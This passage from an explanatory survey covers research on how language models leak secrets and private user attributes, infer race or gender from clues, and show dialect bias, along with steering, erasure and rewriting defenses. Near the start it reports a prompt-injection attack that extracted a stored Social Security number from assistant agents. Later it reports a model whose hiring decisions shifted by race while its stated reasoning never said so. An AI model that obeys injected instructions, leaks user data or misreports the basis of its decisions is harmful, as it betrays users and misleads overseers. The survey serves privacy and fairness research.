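The results above came from passively reading ordinary answers. In a separate test, an attacker could also slip instructions to a personal-assistant agent that held a made-up Social Security number. The attack recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though neither model revealed it when asked directly. But Opus 4.6 also wrote the number in plain text in 69 of 70 trials, so for that model the attack mostly shows that refusal failed, and a hidden signal was hardly needed.

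### Personal memories

The experiment closest to the shopping assistant used personal memories, such as health conditions and financial events, of the kind companies store to personalize a model's answers. Fairoze and colleagues put a random selection of one fictional user's memories in Opus 4.6's prompt, gave the model routine tasks, and tried to tell from its output whether the prompt had included a particular memory.

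They scored each method by its advantage, which is the share of present memories it flags minus the share of absent memories it wrongly flags. Their method, trained on Opus 4.6's own output, flagged 64% of the present memories and 32% of the absent ones, for an advantage of 0.319. Privacy tests usually rely on a judge, a language model that only reads the text for signs that it mentions the memory. A judge of this kind flagged 8% of the present memories and 2% of the absent ones, for an advantage of 0.058.

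Part of this gap exists because the judge flagged memories less readily. When the researchers set their own method to the same false alarm rate as the judge, it detected 14% of the memories that were present, compared with the judge's 8%. A single flag is also weak evidence. If 5% of customers have "pregnant" among their stored memories, a flag at the rates above raises the probability for a particular customer to about 10%. An observer with many outputs could learn more if the errors weren't the same each time. The test covered only one profile and one model, but it shows that the usual kind of judge can pass a text that still carries information about the user.

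### What a ban leaves inside the model

If a banned subject keeps affecting the output, some trace of it should be visible in the model's activations. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for such a trace, mainly in the small model Llama 3.1 8B. They used 17 concepts. For the white bear, they gave the model prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone, with an instruction to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one.

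They trained probes to tell whether a concept was present. At one early layer, the average probe score was 0.07 with no added instruction, 0.88 with the ban and 0.87 with the instruction to include the concept. But the ban contains the words "white bear", so a high score might only reflect the presence of those words in the prompt.

As a control, Ramnauth and Scassellati banned a description, such as a large white mammal living in arctic regions, instead of the name. The average score across layers was 0.55, compared with 0.14 for no instruction and 0.77 for the instruction to include the concept. Two other small models gave the same ordering. The control shows that the probe isn't just recognizing the name. But a description that identifies a white bear still brings up white bears, so the control only partly removes the confound. When the researchers read the activations only at the last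 word, the effect of the ban peaked at the third layer and then faded, which could simply be the model processing the instruction.

Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weights each earlier word when it computes the next one. Ramnauth and Scassellati expected a ban on a concept to draw more attention to the words naming it than an instruction to include it would, but the ban drew slightly less, about 1.0% compared with 1.2%. Some individual attention heads, the small units that do this weighting, showed a clear increase under the ban, but the experiment doesn't establish what those heads contribute to the output.

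An older study gives better evidence that models attend to a forbidden word to avoid saying it. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2 questions while forbidding the correct answer. For example, they asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in and banned "California". They swapped parts of the network's internal activity between runs with different banned words, and found that about 35 of its 1,057 components were enough to produce the full suppression of the banned word. The ten most important attention heads among these components gave nearly 20% of their attention to the forbidden word, compared with under 1% for the remaining heads.

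Ramnauth and Scassellati also looked for leakage by measuring how close the output's meaning was to the banned concept. The average similarity was 0.275 with no instruction, 0.284 with the ban and 0.395 with the instruction to include the concept. They take the small rise under the ban as leakage. However, when they banned something unrelated, such as flowers, the similarity to the original concept was 0.299, so the text was closer to the concept than when the concept itself was banned. Outright mentions of the concept complicate this comparison, because they appeared in 10% of the outputs with no instruction and 12% of those with the unrelated ban. Holtzman and West's stories are much stronger evidence that a ban leaves something for a reader to find.

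### The white bear in people and models

The bear comes from a 1987 psychology experiment. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues had 34 students say their thoughts aloud and ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. Students trying not to think of one still did so more than once a minute. Students who suppressed the thought first and were then told to think of the bear did so about 22 times in five minutes, compared with 16 times for students who had not suppressed it first. The standard explanation is that one mental process looks for distractions while another monitors for the forbidden thought, and this monitoring keeps the thought easy to recall.

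The evidence that suppressing a thought makes people think it more is weaker than its fame suggests, which limits the analogy with a model that has to process a word in order to avoid it. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) pooled 31 studies and found that trying to suppress a thought made it more frequent at the time only when people were also under some other mental load. The later rebound appeared with or without a load. However, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) notes that this rebound was no longer statistically significant once the same analysis corrected for bias from small studies. People without a load generally do have the thought less often while they are trying to suppress it.

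Models don't clearly show the strong version of the effect either. In that version, a banned concept would be more active than one the model has been told to include, but Ramnauth and Scassellati mostly found the reverse. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for Claude models that were told to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" while copying out a sentence. The word's trace was weaker when they were told not to think about it, though in most models it was still stronger than the trace of words the prompt didn't mention. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found the same gap between "imagine" and "do not think about" instructions in a model that processes images.

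*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a rebound in most of the nine open models tested, meaning that a word became more likely soon after an instruction not to mention it. But the comparison prompts either had a long stretch of text after the ban or had no ban at all. Any recent mention of a word tends to make a language model more likely to repeat it, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the ban itself.

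The decoy is a better parallel. In a second experiment, Wegner and colleagues gave some students something specific to think about instead of the bear, and these students had a smaller rebound.

### Whether more capable models leak more

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that leakage is a by-product of capability, because a model that follows instructions better is also more sensitive to whatever its prompt contains. Holtzman and West's results within the Llama and Gemma families are consistent with this, as is an experiment with the open model OLMo 3 32B, in which successive training stages after the first reduced an observer's uncertainty about a two-digit secret from 2.91 bits to 1.37.

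Comparisons between companies' models are less convincing. Fairoze and colleagues found that models with higher ratings on a public leaderboard wrote less varied digits, which they treat as a sign of leakage. This result also comes from eight models, and removing either of two of them makes it statistically insignificant, so they call it only suggestive. One of the two is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model that leaks heavily.

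GPT-5.4's stories under the plain ban revealed almost nothing about the secret, but Fairoze and colleagues recovered 99.5% of the digits in its two-digit secrets. A model probably needs a certain level of capability to leak at all, since it has to keep track of the secret through a long text and have several plausible things to write. Above that level, the task and how the developer trained the model seem to matter at least as much as capability.

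### Leaving the secret out of the prompt

None of the instructions in these experiments reliably stopped leakage in open-ended text. A filter that searched the output for the secret word wouldn't have caught the stories, because the word never appeared in them. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a real defense has to make the model's output nearly independent of the secret. This may be feasible for a short code, because developers could train the model to write the protected number exactly as often as any other. For a fact in ordinary language, nobody can list everything that would have to stay the same, and the researchers say it is unclear how to train a model to keep its output independent of such a fact.

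A fixed reply reveals nothing about the secret. Opus 4.6 wrote the same joke about atoms for 11 secrets, so the joke didn't reveal which of the 11 was in the prompt. But for open-ended writing, leaving the secret out of the prompt is the only remedy considered here that doesn't rely on the model's behavior. The prompt must also contain no other clues, such as the customer's recent purchases, from which the model could infer what the note said.

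Removing the note also prevents the assistant from steering the customer away from skin creams with retinoids. No technique can keep that advice and remove all leakage, because the advice is useful only if it depends on whether she is pregnant. A developer can still limit the leakage by supplying the note when the customer asks about skin cream and withholding it when she asks for a bedtime story.

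## Guessing personal details from conversation and text

An assistant may infer a pregnancy from what the customer says, even if its prompt doesn't mention one. Language models also guess users' age, gender, race and income, sometimes from clues as slight as a favorite soup, and seldom mention doing so.

### What small talk gives away

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) studies these guesses using 14,000 scripted conversations with three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The scripts cover 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. In each conversation, a simulated user says hello and then asks for advice six times, about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends and family. Some users mention only neutral subjects such as bread, while others mention things stereotypically linked to one group, such as miso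 soup for Asian people or beer for men. Some users state their identity in the greeting.

The researchers asked the models directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, such as by requesting a story about the user attending a festival from their culture. They also trained probes on the greetings alone to detect which identity, if any, a user had stated. To use a probe later in the conversation, they inserted the words "I think the race of this user is" and applied the probe to the model's activations.

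When users hadn't stated an identity, the models rarely named the stereotyped group in answer to direct questions. After six rounds of stereotyped chat, they did so in at most 2.4% of answers, and Gemma never did. But after chat with Asian associations, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral chat. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

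The probes' training greetings didn't mention miso soup, so the probes can't have learned that link themselves. But they may have responded to the subject of the conversation rather than to a belief about the user, because miso soup is an Asian food regardless of who eats it. The inserted sentence also prompts the model for a guess it might not otherwise have made. Gemma's readings are also unreliable in absolute terms, since its age probe classified nearly every user as a child, even after neutral chat.

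The indirect requests are better evidence because they show how a guess affects the answers. Llama named an Asian group in 25.8% of these answers after chat with Asian associations and in 2.1% after neutral chat. One of its festival stories featured Korean street food and K-pop. Gemma's indirect answers referred to a woman 40.2% of the time after stereotypically female chat, about twice the rate after neutral chat. But Gemma named an Asian group in only 0.2% of its indirect answers, although the probe reading was 98.8%. The researchers counted only explicit mentions, which would miss a story about Lunar New Year. Even so, a strong probe reading was a poor guide to how much the guess affected the output.

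When a model doesn't answer the direct question, the reason is also hard to determine. Some users stated their income group at the start and then discussed neutral subjects. Six rounds later, Gemma's probe still identified the group 99.8% of the time, but Gemma never stated it when asked. A model that won't repeat what the user has told it may also be withholding a guess of its own, like the gender model that was trained to deny.

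Stereotypes also made Gemma less likely to repeat a race the user had stated. When Black users gave their race and then discussed neutral subjects, Gemma stated it correctly 72% of the time. When they discussed subjects with Asian associations, the rate fell to 26%, though Gemma never answered "Asian".

### Replacing a guess and removing one

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the guesses by steering the model at ten layers while it answered the test questions. They used the probe's weights for a chosen class as the steering direction.

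In one experiment, users stated an identity and then discussed things associated with another group. Steering the model toward the stated identity made it rate that group as the most likely one in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. The model also named that group more often in both direct and indirect answers. Steering too hard made Gemma answer with only the group's name.

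In the other experiment, the users had stated nothing, and the researchers steered the model toward "no information", a class that the probe had learned from greetings such as "Hello, how are you?" This made the stereotyped group less likely for some attributes, but the indirect answers generally named that group more often. Direct answers hardly changed, so a tester who relied on them would not have noticed any harm.

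A plausible explanation is that a stated identity gives the model something else to write about, as the decoy word did for Llama 4's stories. The model needs a culture to write a story about "my culture", and "no information" doesn't supply one. The miso soup is also still in the conversation, so the model can draw the same conclusion again. Even when the steering replaced the guess, it may have outweighed the guess rather than erased it.

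Deleting whatever encodes the guess might work better, but it could be hard to find. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B filled in the gender field of an imaginary encyclopedia entry about a user who, for example, enjoyed lifting weights. The paper notes that the model's inferences about the user are hard to access because the model doesn't keep them at a fixed position in the text.

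Replacing a guess works only if the developer knows the right answer. If a user has said nothing about race, any replacement would be another guess.

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to guess who had written each one. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, usually choosing "male", "white" and "urban", while GPT-5 almost always declined. An instruction to abstain eliminated nearly all guesses about gender and race.

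Panda and colleagues also compared three models' ordinary answers with their answers when the prompt specified a gender. The ordinary answers were slightly closer in meaning to the answers for the gender the model had guessed. For questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, the average distance was 0.93 to the "male" answer and 0.96 to the "female" one. This small difference hardly matters in advice about cruises, but it might matter when a model assesses a job applicant or a defendant. The comparison didn't include the instruction to abstain, so it doesn't show whether that instruction removes the difference or only stops the model from stating its guess.

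### Taking the clues out of a text

People leave similar clues in what they post online. Researchers had predicted private traits from Facebook likes by 2013, but language models made this kind of profiling much easier, because the person doing it only has to paste in someone's comments and ask. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues showed that models could infer traits such as age, location and income from Reddit comments that didn't state them.

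Such a request looks harmless, so models rarely refuse it. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers also can't weaken the reasoning behind these inferences without making their models less useful. A third option, besides training a model to refuse and changing its weights or activations, is to change the text. Removing the clues is a form of capacity removal because the model loses the premises it needs, but only for that text, and its general abilities stay intact.

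Yan and colleagues built two defenses that an author can apply before posting. The first, TRACE, removes clues. It uses one model's attention to find the words that seem to matter most to a guess about the author. A second model makes the guess, explains it step by step, and rewrites the passages it relied on. These steps repeat until the guess becomes too uncertain, up to a maximum of five times.

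The second defense, RPS, adds a short string of text to the author's writing without changing the original words. A program finds the string by trial and error, keeping changes that make a model more likely to begin its reply with a refusal. The search requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, so Yan and colleagues used RPS only on open models.

The table shows how often models guessed correctly from a set of synthetic comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting.

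| Model making the guess | Original text | Clues removed | Refusal string added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2% | 21.3% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 18.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 7B version | 49.7% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 26.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 23.8% | not tested | not tested |

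Together, the two defenses cut accuracy on the open models from around 50% to below 5%. Most of the drop came from refusals, after which an attacker can still guess at random, so the drop overstates the protection. When Yan and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess, accuracy under the combined defense was 13% to 14%.

On Llama 2 13B, removing clues lowered accuracy on gender from 79% to 53%, while the refusal string lowered it to zero. If about half the writers of the texts were men and half were women, 53% is barely better than chance, and an attacker who gets a refusal can still guess at random. Yan and colleagues instead see the result as a weakness of removing clues when an attribute has few possible values. Removing clues lowered accuracy on location from 74% to 7%, but on income only from 51% to 41%.

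### How well the two defenses hold up

The author controls what goes into the post but not which model an attacker uses or what the attacker asks. Once the author removes a clue, no reader of the post can use it. The refusal string protects the author only if the attacker's model responds to it and the attacker leaves it in place.

The string still worked well on 100 differently worded requests written by GPT-4. A string tuned on three Llama models at once also worked on two newer Llama models, reducing accuracy to 0% on one and 6.9% on the other, but this shows transfer only within one model family.

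Qwen2.5 7B was harder to stop because it would start by refusing and then answer anyway. For this model, the researchers searched for a string that made it name a wrong attribute. Accuracy fell from 57.5% to 10.3%.

The string protected text less well against attackers who suspected it was there. When they trimmed or cleaned the text first, their accuracy with Llama 2 7B rose from 1.7% to between 24% and 27%. With Llama 3.1 8B, cleaning raised it from zero to 34%. These rates are still well below those for undefended text, but no lower than those achieved by removing the clues.

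Removing clues does more damage to the text. A language model scored the rewritten comments on meaning, readability and invented details. They averaged 87 out of 100 when GPT-4o did the rewriting and 81 when GPT-3.5 did. In one example, a man from Montreal recalls his teenage love of James Bond films. The rewritten version mentions only "famous movies" and "a person in a city". This changed the attacker's guess from male to female, but the post was no longer about James Bond.

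Comments with the refusal string scored 98% for similarity to the originals, on a different scale. This score reflects how little the string changes the overall meaning, not whether a model will still translate or summarize the post for someone with no interest in profiling its author.

People who try to remove these clues from a text usually fail. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed short texts to 240 people in the United States and asked which of eight personal attributes a model could infer from each. The participants did only slightly better than chance. The researchers then told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent the inference, and 28% of the rewrites succeeded. ChatGPT's rewrites succeeded more often, and those by Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, succeeded less often. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least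 effective, presumably because it changes the wording but keeps the information behind the inference. Making details vaguer or more ambiguous worked better.

### Chat logs without the personal statements

Companies and researchers share chat logs after removing names and statements about identity, assuming the rest is safe. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested this with the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. Llama 3.3 70B first removed every message it classified as containing a direct statement of age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Zaman and Garimella then prompted the same model to guess each user's details from the remaining messages.

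They scored the guesses with F1, which combines the share of a group's members the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. A perfect score is 1.

| What the model guessed | Always choosing the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

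When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of the user's messages. For age it typically needed 70%.

The score for country is less surprising than it looks, because many of the Brazilians are identifiable from their use of Portuguese and the filter didn't specifically target statements about where a user lives. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names or only flagged them for a separate analysis. Gender is a better test of inference from indirect clues, because the filter targeted statements about it.

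The model relied heavily on stereotypes. It correctly guessed the gender of 89% of the men but only half of the women, and in its explanations it often treated technical subjects as a sign that the user was a man. It placed only 53% of the Pakistani users in the right country, often taking fluent English or technical skill as evidence that they lived in the United States or Britain. It didn't recognize any of the 59 users aged 45 or over as being in that age range.

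These errors protect privacy in one sense, since the model doesn't infer the person's actual gender. But an advertiser who relied on the model's guesses would treat a female programmer as a man, and removing explicit statements of gender also removes the evidence that could correct the mistake.

### Private facts in helpful messages

An assistant can also pass clues on to other people. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the stored memories of fictional users and had them reply to routine messages about hotels, travel, meals or meetings. The memories included three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or financial distress. The researchers combined ten users, ten attributes and ten tasks, then removed implausible pairings such as pregnant men, leaving 950 test cases.

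Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, played the recipient. It received only the reply and made at most three guesses about the sender's private attributes. Unlike the observer in Fairoze and colleagues' experiments, it had no special training on the assistant's earlier output. The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records. They also subtracted the rate at which the recipient guessed the attribute when those records were absent.

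Each model wrote five replies per case, and a case counted as a leak if any reply leaked personal details, so the rates below are higher than they would be for a single reply. The privacy instruction was not to overshare and to include only the personal details the recipient needed.

| Assistant | Attribute named: no instruction | Attribute named: privacy instruction | Attribute inferred: no instruction | Attribute inferred: privacy instruction |
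|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

The instruction reduced both kinds of leakage, and the share of replies that met all the task's requirements fell by at most 2.3 percentage points. But three of the models still let the recipient infer the attribute in 16% to 25% of cases, though they almost never named it. For pregnancy, the clues included requests for fully cooked food, non-alcoholic drinks and an aisle seat.

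Some of the gap arises because Huang and colleagues counted a reply as naming an attribute only if it contained a word from a fixed list, such as "diabetes" or "diabetic". A message about carrying insulin on a flight didn't count, though it states the condition almost outright. Requests for a quiet room or a low-salt meal are subtler, and a longer word list would not catch them without blocking many harmless messages.

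The researchers also removed the name of the attribute from the memories. For example, a tax record that had mentioned type 1 diabetes now listed only supplies such as insulin and a glucose monitor. Under the privacy instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol leaked about as much with the edited records (25.3%) as with the originals (25.2%). Replacing the records with a bare statement that the user had the condition lowered leakage to 17.8%. The detailed records gave the assistant more to pass on, and a recipient could infer diabetes from a mention of insulin even if the assistant hadn't. Having GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer didn't reduce leakage, which was 28.6% on the highest setting.

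Huang and colleagues suggest giving the assistant only the memories that a task requires, or having a second model remove revealing details before the message goes out. They didn't test either remedy. Their measure compares each reply with one written without the sensitive records, so withholding those records would reduce measured leakage to zero. But without them, the assistant couldn't arrange a refrigerator for a diabetic traveler who hadn't thought to ask for one. With them, it could ask the hotel whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning the medicine.

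## Racial bias that is no longer stated but still affects decisions

Language models can guess a user's race from small talk, and similar clues can change how they judge people. Developers have worked hard to stop models from making racist statements. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this work had also changed the models' judgments.

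### The same tweet in two dialects

The researchers gave models tweets in African American English and in standard American English. For 2,019 of the tweets, they had versions in both dialects with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each tweet into an unfinished sentence about the person who had said it, then compared the probabilities the model gave to various adjectives, jobs or verdicts as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers also used unpaired tweets, which control less strictly for content but are more realistic, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things. The two sets gave similar results, and the figures below combine them.

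"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

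The dialect also affected decisions. In a made-up trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. The trial results show that the way a defendant writes can change the result when the model has little other evidence, but they don't predict what a model would do with a real case file.

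Hofmann and colleagues found evidence that the models' bias is not just a general bias against dialects or departures from standard English. But the experiment doesn't show how the bias arises. A model might infer that the speaker is Black and then apply a stereotype. Or it might link the dialect directly to words like "lazy", having learned this from web pages that mock the dialect, without representing the speaker's race at all. Only the first involves an unstated conclusion about race, and a remedy that works for one may fail for the other.

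### What human feedback changed

Developers train models on human feedback by having people rate answers and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. To see the effect of this training, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which did not have it, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. They scored the favorability of each model's top five adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

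| What the prompt contained | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is large and statistically significant, while the small change in the second could easily be due to chance. The gap between the model's statements about Black people and its associations with their dialect more than doubled because only the statements improved.

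The researchers didn't run the trial and job tests before and after human feedback training, so they can't say how that training affected the decisions. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which both had it, showed the same biases in verdicts, sentences and jobs as the older models, so it evidently hadn't removed them. Larger models understood African American English better and showed less bias when a prompt named African Americans, but they showed more bias when only the dialect suggested the speaker's race.

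### Newer models

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini). The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. All three rated the standard English version better on nearly every trait. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time, and grew when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about half. This is worrying for hiring, where an employer may well ask a model to rank applicants against each other.

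Some of this may not be prejudice about people, because the researchers asked for ratings of the tweet, not its author. The gaps were widest for traits such as articulation and sophistication, which partly depend on how formal the language is. The researchers tried to train the bias out of Llama by teaching it to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had given the standard one. This narrowed the gap for only about half the traits, and the results were inconsistent when the two versions appeared together.

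*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on judgments about tenants, neighbors and roommates. On average, negative adjectives such as "shady" were about 17% more probable after a statement in African American English than after the same statement in standard English. All ten models showed this effect for roommates and nine showed it for neighbors, but it was small. Swapping trivial details, such as whether a person liked red or blue, changed the probabilities nearly as much. Some opposites also became more probable together, including "dirty" and "clean", which looks more like difficulty with unfamiliar text than like a stereotype.

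In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of résumés that differed only in whether the applicant had a distinctively Black or White name, and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favored White names by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a field experiment with large American employers. Of the 13 models released since, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. The study included only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a reversal depends heavily on that model being typical of its time.

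Giving an applicant a distinctively Black name is close to stating their race, and discrimination researchers have used such names for decades, so developers have had good reason to test for this cue. Dialect is a less obvious cue, and the associations with it have lasted longer. None of these newer studies repeated the trial and job tests with dialect, so it is unclear whether the latest models would still convict a defendant more readily for writing in African American English.

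### When a model doesn't register race

If models respond well to names and badly to dialect, the reason may be that they handle race carefully only when they register it. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument using the words "black" and "white", which can refer to race or color. It compares two versions of Llama 3 70B with the same initial training. One had also gone through alignment, the later training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. This isolates the effect of alignment better than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which may differ in other ways.

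In some prompts, the model had to say how much it agreed with a stereotype, such as that black is related to revolvers and white to wallets. In others, it had to pair the words itself. An unbiased model should reject the stereotypes and pair "black" with the negative words half the time.

| Llama 3 70B | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
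| Paired "black" with the negative words | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the stated bias but made the unstated bias much worse. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the aligned model gave the negative words to the Black names only 38.5% of the time, a bias in the opposite direction that also appeared in most of the résumé tests.

To find out why, the researchers studied a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts into a question that asked whether a blank referred to race or color. Activations from the aligned version shifted the answer toward color almost exactly as much as activations from prompts that mentioned color. Activations from the unaligned version favored neither answer much. Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment made the model less likely to represent race when the text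 was ambiguous, and suggest that its safeguards didn't engage as a result. If they are right, a model that represented race without mentioning it would do less harm than one that didn't represent it.

The researchers reduced the bias by making the model more likely to treat the words "black" and "white" as racial. Replacing its activations for the two words with ones taken from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial lowered them to about 42%. Agreement with stated stereotypes also fell. However, fine-tuning made the model more likely to offer positive remarks about race instead of answering. This happened in 0.7% of replies before fine-tuning, 3.7% after fine-tuning only the earlier layers of the network, and about 17% after fine-tuning the later layers or all of them.

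It's debatable whether these pairings are racial bias. If the aligned model reads "black" as a color, pairing it with "guilty" may reflect the color's traditional symbolism. Sun and colleagues count it as bias anyway because a reader could plausibly take it as racial. They didn't observe any safeguards switching on or off, so that part of the explanation is a guess based on the pattern of results. They tested only one ambiguous pair of words in one family of models, and they didn't test dialect.

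Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found a similar pattern with dialect. They gave two small open models 2,219 prompts on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be a Black man, but almost never when the user wrote the instruction in African American English. The answers to dialect users were also less sanitized, with more negative content. This fits the idea that safeguards respond to race when it is stated but not when it is implied. However, the dialect prompts were also chattier than the standard ones, opening with "Yo", and this alone may have made the models more compliant.

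### Removing race from the model

Other researchers have reduced bias by doing the reverse, removing information about race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first told models not to let race or gender influence a hiring decision, which worked in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates, favoring Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

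The models' written reasoning did not reveal this. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but never mentioned either in its reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models. As in steering, they got a direction *u*, here of length 1, from the difference in average activations between texts about Black people and texts about White people. If *v* is the model's activation at some point while it reads a résumé, the edit is

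v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far *v* points along the race direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, every résumé sits at the midpoint, whoever the applicant is. The researchers did this at every layer, and did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points depending on the model.

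The edit is also a causal test. Removing the race direction eliminated most of the gap, so the models must have been using something encoded along it, even though their outputs never mentioned race.

This result is compatible with that of Sun and colleagues, although the remedies were opposite. In the hiring test, the bias depended on the model's representation of race, so removing that representation helped. In the word test, the bias appeared when the model was not representing race, so there was little to remove, and adding the representation helped. Which remedy suits dialect depends on the question that Hofmann and colleagues' experiment left open. If a model links African American English directly to "lazy", erasing race would leave that link intact and might also disable any safeguard that depends on detecting race.

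A developer can also remove the clue from the prompt. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the quality of three models' answers varied with the identity users stated, such as religion or education. Telling the models to ignore identity reduced this variation by 73% on one test, but increased it by 32% on a test of whether they refuse harmful requests. Deleting the statement whenever it was irrelevant to the question reduced the variation by 57% to 89% across four tests. But this method detects explicit statements, so it would leave a user's dialect unchanged.

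### What erasure guarantees

Researchers call the removal of an attribute from a model's internal representations concept erasure. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what it takes to hide an attribute from linear classifiers, the kind that add up weighted features. They proved that activations *X* give such a classifier no help in predicting a group *Z* exactly when every group has the same average:

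E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every group z

Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

They tested it on a classifier that predicted people's professions from the language model BERT's activations on short biographies. Erasing gender lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Before the erasure, the classifier's success in recognizing a person's profession differed between men and women by 0.198, on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasure reduced the difference to 0.084, but when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, it rose to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement.

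Two groups can have the same average activations and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose one number in the activations is always 0 for men, and either −1 or 1 for women, equally often. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing from the number, but anyone who checks whether it is 0 can identify every person's gender. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

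### Proxies

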